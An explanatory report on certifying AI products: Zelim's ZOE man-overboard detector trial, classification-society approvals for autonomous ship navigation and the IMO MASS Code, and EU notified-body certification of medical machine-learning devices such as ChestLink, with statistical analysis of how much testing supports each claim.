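The Maritime Executive's *Zelim’s ZOE Becomes First Fully Certified Man-Overboard Detection System* (2026) reproduces Zelim's press release about the trial. ZOE ran continuously for 90 days over the winter while Ambition was under way. It detected 97% of the simulated falls and raised fewer than one false alarm a day. Zelim's chief executive, Sam Mayall, called the false-alarm rate "considerably lower" than the standard's limit but gave no exact figure.

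The release does not state how many falls the testers simulated or give separate results for day and night, for different weather or for different parts of the ship. No full test report appears to be public.

Published accounts of Lloyd's Register's earlier tests of ZOE give different detection rates. Crew Center's *First AI-Based Man Overboard Detection System Installed* gives 98% for the first two phases, while CruiseMapper's *Zelim tests AI-based MOB/man overboard detection system on Ambassador Ambition cruise ship* gives 96.8% at distances of up to 337 metres. Both figures may be correct for different tests, but outsiders cannot tell without the test reports.

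MARSS disclosed more about the trial of its own system, MOBtronic. MARSS and a classification society it did not name carried out more than 100 simulated falls from several positions, at different speeds and at all times of day and night. The system detected every fall and averaged 0.45 false alarms a day over more than 90 days. *Man-overboard detection tech passes final ISO test* (Tung, 2026) reported the result on 3 February, ten weeks before Zelim's announcement. Zelim's claim to have the "first fully certified" detector therefore depends on the difference between passing the tests and holding a certificate. In its release, Zelim also claims more narrowly that ZOE is the first system permanently installed on a cruise ship with an ISO 21195 certificate from Lloyd's Register.

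### Why nobody had to look inside the model

ISO 21195 has requirements for power supply, vibration, alarms, data storage and protection against tampering. It has no section on training data or on how the software reaches its decisions, so a detector that used hand-written rules instead of a model would face the same test.

The test works because the task is narrow and success is easy to see. The testers know when a dummy went over the side and whether the system raised an alarm. They don't have to understand how the model recognises a person or judge whether its developer followed good practice. The standard also sets the pass mark in advance, whereas Bureau Veritas lets a provider propose and justify its own thresholds.

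False alarms are fairly easy to count, since the crew can replay the video and see a bird or someone cleaning a deck. Missed falls are harder to count because the system logs nothing when it misses one, and the crew may never learn where or when the person went overboard. Ninety days of normal service can therefore produce a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, but almost everything known about misses comes from the simulated falls.

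The two error rates also affect the crew differently. According to Travel Weekly Asia, 18 to 20 people fall from cruise ships in an average year, across the whole industry. At MOBtronic's rate of 0.45 false alarms a day, a single ship would have about 164 a year. Nearly every alarm that a crew member reviews will therefore be false, and the detection rate does not measure whether the crew member keeps reviewing them carefully.

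### How many falls are enough

If the simulated falls are independent, a detector with a true detection rate of 95% has a 5.1% chance of detecting all of 58 falls and a 4.8% chance of detecting all of 59. If a detector detects all 59, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that its true detection rate is at least 95%.

Every miss increases the number of falls needed to support the same claim.

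| Misses | Falls needed to show at least 95% detection | Detection rate in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 100% |
| 1 | 93 | 98.9% |
| 3 | 153 | 98.0% |
| 5 | 208 | 97.6% |
| 10 | 336 | 97.0% |

ZOE missed about 3% of its simulated falls. If there were 100 falls and it detected 97, the lower limit for its true rate is the value of *p* at which a detector would have only a 5% chance of doing that well:

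Σ C(100, *k*) (1 − *p*)^*k* *p*^(100 − *k*) = 0.05, summed over *k* = 0, 1, 2, 3 misses.

The solution is about 0.924, so the trial would support a claim of at least 92.4% detection, which is below the reported pass mark. If the 97% came from 32 detections in 33 falls instead, the lower limit would be only about 86%. With 336 falls, a 97% result would be just enough to support a claim of at least 95%.

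If the standard applies its 95% requirement to the falls in the test, ZOE's 97 out of 100 is a pass. But a detector with a true detection rate of 93% would also catch at least 95 of 100 falls, and so pass, about 29% of the time.

By the same calculation, 100 detections in 100 falls, roughly what MARSS reported, would support a claimed detection rate of at least 97%. MARSS's false-alarm figure is also fairly reliable. At 0.45 a day, there would be about 40 false alarms in 90 days, which puts the long-run rate below 0.6 a day with 95% confidence if the alarms are independent.

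A much smaller trial can still be useful if its result isn't overstated. The Maritime Executive's *Cruise-Industry Tech Could Detect Man-Overboard Events on U.S. Navy Ships* (2026) describes how Navy engineers mounted two thermal cameras on a test ship and threw a rubber dummy over the side. The engineers said the system "worked perfectly". At the same level of confidence, one successful throw supports a claim of only a detection rate of at least 5%, and ten successes in ten throws would support at least 74%. The Navy team reasonably called its result a proof of concept.

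Fifty drops from the same railing on a calm afternoon would support a weaker claim than these calculations suggest. An average can also hide a weakness. If ZOE detected all 80 simulated falls by day but missed three of 20 at night, it would score 97% overall but only 85% at night. Collier says most real falls happen at night.

### Other ships, bad weather and new software

ISO defines the normal operating conditions for the test as waves of up to 2.5 metres, no rain or snow, and a ship's speed of up to 25 knots. These limits are effectively a small operational design domain. Performance may get worse outside them, and ISO says it is "not currently possible to quantify that degradation".

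Mayall points out that the trial took place in winter and exposed ZOE to difficult weather and seas. This is good evidence about false alarms, because the system was running throughout. It is evidence about detection only if the testers also simulated falls in that weather, and the release does not say whether they did. Crews may have good reason not to launch and recover dummies in a storm, so detection is likely to be tested least in the worst conditions.

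The standard also limits its detection requirement to people taller than 1.466 metres, a height that an average child passes at about 11 or 12. Zelim advertises ZOE as the first certified system that can detect both adults and children, but acknowledges that the standard does not require child detection. ZOE may well detect children, but a buyer would need results from tests with a smaller dummy to know how reliably it does so.

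The trial also took place on only one ship. On a larger ship, the cameras may be higher or further apart, a person may fall farther, and balconies or lifeboats may block part of the view. Bright deck lights or spray could affect one camera position and not another. A short set of simulated falls after each installation would catch a badly placed camera, although 20 successful drops on their own would support a claim of only 86% detection for that ship.

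Software updates may be the hardest problem for a certificate based on field performance. The standard requires the crew to make notes on false alarms, which a developer could use to improve the model. If Zelim used them to make ZOE ignore seabirds, the new version might also miss some people, since the simplest way to reduce false alarms is to require stronger evidence before raising an alarm. The 97% figure applies to the version tested on Ambition, and it is unclear from Zelim's announcement whether the certificate covers later versions.

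Testing every update for another 90 days at sea would be impractical. Zelim could instead run each new version on saved video of the simulated falls to check quickly whether it misses any that earlier versions detected. But the recordings become a weaker test each time developers adjust the model to do well on them, so someone would still have to stage new falls from time to time. ISO is reviewing the 2020 edition of the standard and could use the review to add rules for updates.

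### The AI Register

Lloyd's Register has another way of vouching for AI products. Its AI Register, which it launched on 22 November 2021 according to Maritime London's *Lloyd’s Register launches industry-first Artificial Intelligence Register* (2021), is an online list of AI providers and products that it has certified. Lloyd’s Register said that the list would help shipping companies find "safe and proven" products. Each product has a status, which can come from the society's four-stage scheme for digital twins:

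| Status | What Lloyd's Register examines |
|---|---|
| Digital Twin Ready | The developer's engineering and software practices |
| Digital Twin Approved | A particular product's capabilities and limits, first by analysis and then by testing |
| Digital Twin Commissioned | How the product could miss a serious failure, and what could cause or worsen the miss |
| Digital Twin Live | The product's performance in service |

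A product can be called "certified" on very different evidence. Ready status shows that the developer has sound working methods, but not that the product works. Approved status applies to the product itself. Only Live status depends on results from normal use, as ZOE's certificate does, and even for Live, the scheme's published description gives no minimum detection rate. A buyer can tell from Live status that Lloyd's Register has monitored the product's performance, but not how many faults the product missed.

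The difference is partly due to the products. Lloyd's Register's *AI providers* lists eight companies, including Furuno, Samsung Heavy Industries and BAE Systems, but not Zelim. Most of the descriptions are about monitoring equipment or analysing ship data. Software that predicts engine failures is much harder to test than a man-overboard detector, because a similar test would require wrecking 59 engines to check for a warning each time. Real failures are rare, and a crew that repairs an engine after a warning may never find out whether it would have failed. For such a product, the analysis at the Commissioned stage may be more informative than a few months of service without a missed fault.

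## Autonomous ship navigation: what each stage of approval shows

Classification societies check ship software mainly by reading a description of the system and watching the supplier demonstrate it. Most of this software never undergoes a sea trial like ZOE's. The societies are now adapting this process to software that steers ships, and a developer can get several different approvals before a ship relies on its product. Companies announce all of these approvals in similar language, although some cover only a concept and others cover a working ship.

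### How class approves ordinary ship software

IACS's *Computer-based systems* (2023), usually called UR E22, is the minimum standard for software that its members share. The current version applies to ships ordered since 1 July 2024. It sorts systems into three categories by the consequences of failure. A Category I failure endangers nobody, a Category II failure could eventually become dangerous, and a Category III failure could be dangerous immediately. Closed-circuit television is normally in Category I, engine alarms in Category II, and steering and propulsion controls in Category III. The same product can fall into different categories on different ships.

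| Item | Category I | Categories II and III |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the system and its response to failures | Society may ask to see it | Society must approve it |
| Supplier's reports on software tests | Not required | Society may ask to see them |
| Test at the factory | Not required | Society approves the test plan and attends |
| Tests on board, alone and with other systems | Not required | Society approves the test plans and attends |
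| Records of later software changes | Not required | Society checks them, usually at the annual survey |

The surveyor mostly sees the software from the outside. E22 requires suppliers to use black-box tests, in which the tester changes the inputs and observes the outputs without looking at how the software works. The factory test repeats only "a representative selection" of the tests the supplier has already run. Otherwise, the society relies heavily on the supplier's quality system. It can accept a management-system certificate from an accredited certifier as proof that this system meets a recognised standard, in which case the ship's certificate depends partly on another private certificate.

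This approach suits a conventional steering control. The supplier lists the ways the system can fail, and the surveyor can watch someone disconnect a sensor and see whether the alarm sounds. Representative tests are much harder to choose for a trained model, because passing one gives little assurance about similar cases.

Before updating software, the supplier or shipowner must analyse which functions the change could affect, and afterwards they must check that the other functions still work. Both steps are harder for a retrained model, because any of its behaviour may have changed. The ship could also run several new versions between annual surveys, unless the classification society had to approve the changes in advance.

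IACS also excludes systems that fall under international or national law, such as the navigation equipment required by SOLAS. Autonomous navigation software may take data from a radar that E22 does not cover and send instructions to a steering control that E22 places in Category III.

### What simulator tests have found

A count of the faults these checks miss would be the best evidence of how well they work, but no such count seems to be public. The closest substitute comes from hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which engineers connect a control system to a simulator instead of a ship. The simulator calculates how the thrusters, hull and sensors would respond and sends the results back, so testers can try out failures that would be dangerous at sea. In 2006, Skjetne and Egeland proposed using this method to certify marine control systems.

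DNV's *HIL Testing for Offshore Systems*, a page advertising the service, reports that the company has tested more than 500 control systems since 2002 and found more than 14,000 issues, or about 28 per system. DNV's *Control Systems and Cybernetics Advisory* gives a total of about 1,000 machines and systems, which would lower the average to about 14 if the 14,000 issues came from all of them.

Either average suggests that control software often has many faults when DNV receives it. But DNV does not separate trivial faults, such as a wrong label on a screen, from those that could cause an accident. It recommends the tests for high-risk projects, so the systems it tests may be more complex than most. It also promotes testing early, at the supplier's premises, so the ordinary factory test might have caught some of these faults later.

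The number of faults found also does not show how many remain. To estimate that, two teams would have to test the same system independently. Suppose one team found 28 faults and the other found 20, with 14 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 40. Together the teams found 34, leaving about six. This estimate would probably be too low, because both teams would tend to miss the faults that are hardest to find.

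Simulation is also harder for autonomous navigation than for the systems DNV has mostly tested. Dynamic positioning software, which uses thrusters to hold a ship in place, works from readings such as position, heading and wind. A vessel detector works from camera images, so the simulator would have to reproduce glare, spray and small boats against a dark shore. DNV already supplies simulators for developing autonomous navigation systems, which gives it useful experience. But it may later have to class a ship whose navigation software was tuned on a DNV simulator. If the simulator made fog look too thin, for example, both the developers and the assessors could miss the software's weakness in fog.

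### From a concept to a certified product

The approvals for autonomous navigation do not form a strict ladder. Societies use different names for them, and a developer may skip some. They usually come in roughly this order:

| Approval | What the society examines | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in principle | An early concept | Whether the finished product works |
| Technology qualification | New technology that existing rules do not cover | The rest of the system and the ship that will use it |
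| Design verification | The design of a particular product | The units built to that design and their installation |
| Type approval | The design and tests of its standard functions | The settings and installation on each ship |
| Class notation | Particular functions of a particular ship | Functions outside the notation |

An approval in principle means that the society has found no obvious reason why the concept could not gain full approval later. DNV gave one in 2025 to a controller from the Australian shipbuilder Austal. Such an early review is useful because the developer can still change the design cheaply, but it does not show how often the finished controller would make a mistake.

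Companies sometimes publicise an approval before they have it. At a trade fair in Hamburg, DNV and the shipbuilder Fassmer signed an agreement on autonomous naval vessels, aimed at "the potential award" of an approval in principle. A reader who saw only the two names and the word "approval" could easily think DNV had already approved something.

Technology qualification goes further. In October, ClassNK (2025), a Japanese classification society, announced that it had qualified SAS-IBS, a program by the Korean shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries. SAS-IBS is the planning component of a navigation system called SAS, which also recognises the ship's surroundings and steers the ship through its autopilot. SAS-IBS assesses the risk from nearby vessels and obstacles, works out a safe path to avoid collisions and groundings, and manages alerts.

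ClassNK evaluated which parts of the technology were new, assessed the risks, ran simulation tests and validated the result. Its announcement mentions no sea trial. It also gives no failure rate, number of simulated encounters or description of the operational design domain, so a shipowner cannot tell from it how extensively SAS-IBS was tested or whether any of the simulated encounters took place in a crowded strait.

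Like the motion planner in DNV's ferry study, SAS-IBS depends on accurate data about obstacles. A simulator can give a planner the exact position of every ship, and a good result then doesn't show whether the cameras and radar would have found them. The announcement doesn't make clear whether SAS-IBS uses machine learning. It could follow hand-written rules while a trained model elsewhere in SAS recognises ships.

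The announcement's headline, "ClassNK Issues Technology Qualification for Samsung Heavy Industries", names the company but not the component. ClassNK then wrote that "core functions for achieving autonomous navigation meet the requirements". Both statements are accurate, but a hurried reader could conclude that ClassNK had approved a whole autonomous navigation system.

Design verification applies to a particular product, so the society can check its specifications. In 2023, DNV completed a design verification for HiNAS Control, a navigation system from the Korean company Avikus. A system with a sound design can still fail if the yard mounts a camera badly or someone enters the wrong settings. A customer who hears that DNV has "verified" a product may not realise that the word refers only to the design.

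With type approval, the society also tests the product's standard functions, and the certificate covers later units of the same design. IACS warns that type approval does not normally exempt a Category II or III system from certification on each ship, because its settings and installation vary. This matters especially for cameras, whose view differs from ship to ship. Trained models also make it harder to decide what counts as the same design. Two versions with identical hardware and program code may differ only in the numbers that training produced, yet one may detect fishing boats much better than the other.

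### Class notations for autonomous ships

A class notation applies to a ship rather than a product. DNV's AROS notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships have been available since 1 January 2025, according to *DNV*, a trade news article from Offshore Energy. Their aim is a level of safety "equivalent or higher" compared with conventional ships.

DNV divides its AROS notations by function (navigation, engineering, operations or safety), degree of autonomy (remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy or full autonomy) and place of control (on board, elsewhere or both). There are at most 48 combinations. A ship whose software only advises the officer on watch could have an AROS notation, as could a ship that navigates by itself. A press release that mentions only "AROS" therefore leaves out how autonomous the ship is.

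DNV developed AROS partly because technology qualification had not worked well enough. Vogler, Sames and their DNV colleagues write that judging each project separately led to "inconsistent interpretations of safety expectations" and a lot of extra engineering. AROS adds a set of functional requirements to DNV's earlier guidance on risk assessment. DNV has deliberately kept the framework flexible, which makes sense while designs differ so much. But this could also allow some of the inconsistency that AROS is supposed to reduce.

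"Equivalent" safety is also difficult to demonstrate from experience. Suppose conventional ships of a certain type have one serious collision per 100 years of operation. By the same statistical rule that applies to repeated tests, autonomous ships would need about 300 years of combined operation without a collision to show with 95% confidence that their rate is lower. A fleet of ten would take 30 years, during which the developers would probably replace the software many times. For now, a claim of equivalence must rely mainly on simulations, engineering analysis and near misses.

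In December 2026, the American Bureau of Shipping published rules for vessels under 500 gross tons that normally operate with nobody on board (Schuler, 2026, *ABS Rolls Out Classification Requirements for Unmanned Surface Vessels*). The rules set goals for the structure, machinery, remote and autonomous controls, and safe fallback arrangements. Owners of vessels shorter than 24 metres can choose between classification and independent third-party certification.

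The fallback arrangements matter because ordinary ship rules often assume that someone can step in. Under E22, for example, if a Category II or III function loses its remote control, local or manual controls must make up for the loss. An unmanned vessel has nobody aboard to use them, so it may have to stop or hold its position by itself, and stopping is not always safe in a busy shipping lane.

ABS presents the choice between classification and certification as flexibility for owners, but the choice also means that two similar 20-metre vessels can carry different kinds of approval. Classification normally involves periodic surveys after delivery, so a customer should ask whether certification includes any later checks.

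### The EU's case for a common standard

Most navigation equipment on a ship's bridge must meet IMO performance standards. In *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026), a paper for the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, the European Commission and the 27 EU countries argue that these standards omit the main sources of risk in AI, such as poor data and model design. Their examples include radar that classifies objects, electronic charts that warn of grounding, and radio equipment that ranks distress alerts.

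The Commission argues that certifiers have no objective standard for such equipment, so they must either "decline certification requests" or approve products on inconsistent criteria. Flag states also have no common basis for type approval or for monitoring the equipment in use.

The paper provides little evidence of how often this happens. It names no certifier that has turned down a request and no product that two certifiers have judged differently. Its example of separate approaches is AROS, which DNV created to make approvals more consistent. AROS may make DNV's own decisions more consistent while widening the gap between DNV and other societies. ClassNK assessed SAS-IBS under its own qualification guidelines, and Bureau Veritas uses another approach in the navigation example in NI692.

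The proposed standard would apply only to AI whose failure could endanger people, property or the environment. It would cover risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity, human oversight, transparency and record-keeping, much as the EU's AI Act does. Manufacturers would have to show that their equipment complies, and certifiers would check compliance through the existing type-approval system. The Commission expects no significant extra costs for shipowners, although manufacturers could pass on some of their own costs.

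A list of topics would not by itself make certifiers agree. If the standard required "accurate" detection without a number, one society might accept a detector that finds 90% of small boats while another might require 99%. The standard for man-overboard detectors avoids this problem by setting a single minimum detection rate. Setting a similar figure for collision avoidance would be harder because the danger depends on the traffic, the weather and how much time the ship has to turn. The IMO could still prescribe a common set of test scenarios and require manufacturers to publish the results. Under the Commission's proposed timetable, an IMO sub-committee would draft the standard in 2027 and 2028, and approval would follow.

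### What the Maritime Safety Committee decided

The committee met from 13 to 22 May 2026. The work-programme section of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) lists seven proposals for new work, four of which the committee accepted. The EU's proposal on AI is not among the seven.

This may be because the Commission's document is dated 29 July, two months after the meeting, and the deadline for submissions was 10 February. An earlier version may have reached the committee, because *MSC 111 brief*, by ABS, lists performance standards for AI in marine equipment among the session's "other developments". The committee may have discussed the subject under another agenda item, but it is unclear whether it made a decision. It did approve separate guidelines on maintaining the software of navigation and communication equipment.

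At the same meeting, the committee adopted the MASS Code, a voluntary safety code for autonomous ships that took effect on 1 July. According to *MASS Code*, an article from IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers, the code covers cargo ships over 500 gross tons on international voyages. ABS's new rules therefore cover vessels too small for the code.

DNV's *IMO MSC 111*, a summary of the meeting, explains that the code can apply to a single autonomous function even if a crew does everything else. Approval requires a risk assessment. A human master remains responsible for the ship and must be able to intervene, but may be on shore. Flag states certify both the ship and the centre that controls it remotely. Classification societies also helped shape the system through IACS, which proposed changes to the draft code and its certificates.

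Much of the code sets goals instead of prescribing particular designs. Panos Stavrakakis, a ship's captain who co-chairs IMarEST's group on autonomous ships, welcomes this, arguing in the IMarEST article that prescriptive rules can be a "huge barrier" to efficiency and safety. Certifiers still have to decide what evidence is enough to show that a ship meets a goal. The European Commission expected that the code would not provide sufficient procedures for assessing the reliability or robustness of AI in navigation equipment.

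The committee agreed to an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies will report how the first autonomous ships perform. Japan proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry association One Sea asked for standardised data. If the reports included hours of operation, human interventions and near misses, certifiers could compare the systems they had approved and see which approvals predicted safe performance. Accident reports alone would be much less useful, because there will be few of them and they wouldn't show how many hours the ships had operated safely.

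The committee's working group ran out of time to design this phase, so the committee invited proposals for its next session, in December 2026. The committee aims to adopt a mandatory code in 2030, for entry into force in 2032. Several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. DNV notes that the committee does not have to complete the experience-building phase before it adopts the mandatory code.

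## Medical devices with machine learning under EU notified bodies

Medicine has far more certified machine-learning products than shipping. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) counted 173 AI products for radiology on the European market with a CE mark in March 2023. One law, the Medical Device Regulation, covers medical machine-learning products across the EU, which adopted it in 2017 after a scandal over faulty breast implants.

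### From risk class to certificate

The manufacturer starts by stating the device's intended purpose, which determines its risk class (I, IIa, IIb or III). Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It belongs in class IIb if a decision based on it could seriously harm a patient's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Two products that contain the same model can therefore fall into different classes if the manufacturer intends them for decisions with different levels of risk.

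For devices in class IIa and above, such as pacemakers, a notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation. The documentation includes the risk analysis, the software tests and the clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer uses clinical data to argue that the device is safe and achieves its purpose.

Notified bodies can issue a certificate without reading the full file for every product it covers. In class IIb, the regulation requires them to assess at least one representative device from each group of similar devices. In class IIa, they assess one from each broader category, and they sample further files in later years. The certificate for such software is formally a quality-system certificate that covers a range of devices. It is stronger evidence than a factory's ISO 9001 certificate because reviewers have also read at least some of the product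 files. But a hospital that buys a product from a large manufacturer may not know whether the notified body reviewed that product's file or a similar one.

The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a survey for the European Commission of all 53 notified bodies, reports that they had issued 18,010 certificates for medical devices of all kinds by the end of February 2026. Of these, 11,694 were for quality systems. Type examination, in which the notified body examines a specimen of the product, is the route most like Lloyd's Register's trial of the man-overboard detector, and it accounted for only four certificates.

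After certification, the notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The manufacturer must collect data on how the device performs in use and report serious incidents to the authorities.

### Retraining a certified model

Certified models usually stop learning before they go on sale, because a model that keeps learning soon differs from the one the notified body assessed. Notified bodies do not consider self-learning devices "certifiable" unless the manufacturer can keep them within the limits of the original validation, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), a joint paper by the European and German associations of notified bodies (Team-NB and IG-NB).

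The manufacturer can still retrain the model and release a new version. It has to record which data it used, repeat the tests, update the risk analysis and decide whether the change is significant. A significant change needs a new assessment by the notified body before release.

Team-NB and IG-NB write that a change may count as significant if it exceeds "a threshold", but give no figure. Suppose retraining raises a nodule detector's sensitivity, the share of nodules it finds, from 90% to 93% overall, but lowers it to 85% in patients with scarred lungs. A threshold based on overall sensitivity would not reveal that decline. The manufacturer is also the first to judge whether an update is significant, and it has an incentive to decide that the update is minor because a new assessment takes time and money.

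Notified bodies already spend much of their time on changes to certified devices. By February 2026, they had received 9,724 applications to change existing certificates, about 30% of all applications under the regulation. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's figures do not separate software from other devices, so the share of change applications could be higher or lower for devices with machine learning.

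### What notified bodies ask about AI

The joint paper is a 28-page questionnaire from which manufacturers can learn what assessors are likely to ask. It replaced a German questionnaire that had gone through several versions. The associations describe it as best practice, not as mandatory, and state that its requirements apply to the manufacturer's processes rather than to the product.

| Stage | Examples of questions |
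|---|---|
| Purpose | Did the manufacturer compare AI with other methods? Do the clinical benefits outweigh the added risks? |
| Data | Why are there enough records, and why do they represent the intended patients? |
| Labelling | How many people labelled the data, what training did they have, and who checked their work? |
| Model | How well does it perform on different kinds of cases? Why did the manufacturer not use a simpler model? |
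| Use | Do users understand the results, and do they check them or trust them blindly? |
| After sale | Do data from the field still match the training data? At what threshold will the manufacturer act? |

Some of these questions address gaps in the Bureau Veritas navigation example, which did not identify the kinds of cases that produced its lowest scores or test how quickly the crew would notice a failure.

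The questionnaire contains no pass marks. The manufacturer proposes its own, as under Bureau Veritas' guidance, so two notified bodies could reach different decisions about the same device.

The associations list supporting laws and standards beside their questions, but they list none for five of the eight questions on labelling. A model learns from labels, so an assessor has good reason to ask who made them. But a manufacturer with a poor answer could reply that no rule requires a better one.

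### ChestLink and the normal chest X-ray

Most certified radiology software helps a doctor read an image, but ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, can report some chest X-rays without a doctor. It calculates how likely an adult's chest X-ray is to be free of abnormalities. If the likelihood is high enough, it issues a final report that the X-ray is normal. All other X-rays go to a radiologist.

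ChestLink received its class IIb certification in 2022. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* describes it as the first approved medical imaging software to make diagnoses autonomously. The Swedish imaging company Sectra bought Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*.

The announcement caused some confusion. According to *Autonomous Radiology AI*, by Hardian Health, a consultancy for digital health companies, Oxipit first published its quality-system certificate as proof of the CE mark. It should have published its declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer itself declares that a device meets the legal requirements. Hardian Health later saw the declaration and confirmed that it was correct.

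According to Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?*, the certificate describes ChestLink as a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis and reporting". This wording would also fit software that only advises a radiologist, so a hospital would have to check the intended purpose in the instructions for use to find out whether it may rely on ChestLink alone.

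Oxipit recommends introducing ChestLink in three stages. The hospital first runs the software on old X-rays to estimate how many it could report. The software then drafts reports on new X-rays for staff to check, and it issues final reports by itself only in the third stage. The first two stages let a hospital test the software on its own patients and X-ray machines, which the notified body could not do for every customer.

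### Three studies of ChestLink

Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, ran ChestLink on 9,579 X-rays from primary care in Oulu, Finland. The software correctly classified 1,692 X-rays as normal and missed nine with significant findings. Four of the nine showed a slightly enlarged heart, four a slight clouding of the lungs and one a little fluid around a lung. The researchers calculated a sensitivity of 99.8%, which is the share of abnormal X-rays that the software flagged.

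This result depends on how the study handled disagreements. In 156 cases, ChestLink classified a film as normal although the original radiologist had reported a finding. Two radiologists from the study team reviewed these films and judged 147 of the findings insignificant, such as healed rib fractures. If all 156 counted as misses, the sensitivity would be 96.9%. The review was reasonable, since a healed rib rarely needs treatment, but it could only improve ChestLink's score. When the software and the original report agreed that a film was normal, nobody looked at the image again, so a tumour both had missed would have counted as a success. One author worked for Oxipit.

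Plesner, Müller and colleagues used a stricter standard in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*. Three chest radiologists labelled films from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, and the team compared a commercial tool, which the trade press identified as ChestLink, against those labels. The tool flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal films, a sensitivity of 99.1%, including 616 of the 617 with critical findings.

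AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes the largest study, which a British team presented at a radiology conference. The team compared ChestLink's output with 82,761 existing reports. In 426 cases, the software classified a film as normal but the clinician had reported an abnormality. The team considered 15 of these disagreements clinically significant.

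| | Finland | Denmark | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 9,579 | 1,529 | 82,761 |
| Basis for comparison | Original reports, with a review of disagreements | Labels by three chest radiologists | Original reports |
| Normal films that ChestLink could report | 1,692 (36.4%) | 120 (28.0%) | 9,821 (26.5%) |
| Share of all films | 17.7% | 7.8% | 11.9% |
| Abnormal films classified as normal | 9 | 10, including 1 critical | 426, including 15 clinically significant |

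ChestLink's sensitivity was almost the same in Finland and Denmark, but a normal report was much more likely to be wrong in Denmark. In Finland, 9 of the 1,701 films that ChestLink classified as normal were abnormal, or one in 189. In Denmark, 10 of 130 were abnormal, or one in 13.

Much of this gap probably comes from differing definitions of "normal". The Danish radiologists counted even minor, harmless changes as abnormal, whereas the Finnish team did not. The Danish patients were also sicker, with 72% of films abnormal compared with 52% in Finland. If only critical findings count, the Danish error rate falls to one in 130, but this estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single case, and the 95% upper limit is about 3.6%. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, call for an agreed definition of "normal" before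 hospitals use such software without a radiologist.

Plesner and colleagues also found that the radiologists' original reports identified only 72.3% of the abnormal films. The British team treated such reports as the correct answer, and this low figure is an argument against doing so. It does not show that ChestLink reads X-rays better than radiologists, because the software flagged 1,399 of the 1,529 films as possibly abnormal, and a tool that flagged every film would have a sensitivity of 100%.

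The confidence threshold makes ChestLink cautious. Oxipit also sells ChestEye, which lists findings for a radiologist. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, ChestEye reported no findings for 93 of the 263 patients who had them. That miss rate would be unacceptable in software that replaces the radiologist, so a hospital cannot assume that ChestLink's results apply to another product, even one from the same company.

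Caution reduces the share of X-rays that ChestLink can automate. Oxipit advertises that it can automate up to 30% of the daily X-ray workload, but in these studies the figure was between 8% and 18%. RSNA (2023), the North American radiology society, reported 11.6% for the Danish outpatients. A clinic that mostly screens healthy people might get closer to Oxipit's figure.

The software has also changed since the Finnish study, when it analysed only films taken from the front. The team classified findings visible only from the side as insignificant. Oxipit later added side views, which may well have improved the software, but the 99.8% figure applies to the earlier version.

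### Using ChestLink without a radiologist

In all three studies, clinicians also reported on the films, so the studies do not show what happens when the software's report is the only one. Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows* describes how Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands adopted ChestLink. Nash and colleagues explain that a British hospital could not use ChestLink autonomously, because radiation law requires a human to sign the report. The CE certificate allows Oxipit to sell the product but does not override national rules on medical practice.

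A normal X-ray also does not prove a patient is healthy. Oxipit writes that the software must be sure "the patient is healthy without any doubt", but ChestLink analyses only the image. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who read the referral might recommend the scan.

Without a radiologist, errors are also harder to find. A patient with a false normal report may go home, and the records will then show no disease until someone investigates again. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the films the software reported as normal. The sample would have to be large. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 automated reports a year and 15 of them miss something significant, roughly the British rate. If radiologists re-read 500, they have a 46% chance of finding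 none of the 15 errors. If the number of errors tripled, they would still have a 10% chance of finding none.

Specialists remain divided on autonomy. In an informal RSNA poll, 68.4% of respondents agreed that current AI was not good enough to interpret chest X-rays entirely by itself. ChestLink's task is narrower, since it leaves every suspicious X-ray to a radiologist. Plesner made the same distinction in a later RSNA press release, saying that AI is effective at identifying normal X-rays but "should not be autonomous for making diagnoses".

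### Certified products built on language models

A few certified devices now use large language models. In April 2025, the German engineering association VDE announced that a notified body had certified one of them, Prof. Valmed, in class IIb (VDE, 2025). VDE, which had advised its manufacturer on approval, described it as the first AI-supported clinical decision support tool to reach that class.

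Prof. Valmed is a chatbot for medical professionals. According to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*, its language model searches a database of validated medical sources and answers with references. The Class IIb certificate covers this product only for its stated purpose, not other uses of the underlying language model or patients who ask the chatbot for advice instead of seeing a doctor.

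The references are an important safeguard because they let a doctor check an answer against its source, but they help only if the doctor opens them. An answer can also cite a real guideline but misstate the dose, so an assessor would need to test whether the sources support the answers and whether doctors notice when the sources do not.

The notified bodies' questionnaire is less suited to software that answers doctors' questions in free text than to image software. Its examples of quality measures are for models that classify cases or predict a number, and none are for free text. A manufacturer could instead ask physicians to grade the answers. Finding no dangerous errors in 300 answers would support a claim that fewer than 1% are dangerous, provided the questions resembled those that doctors really ask.

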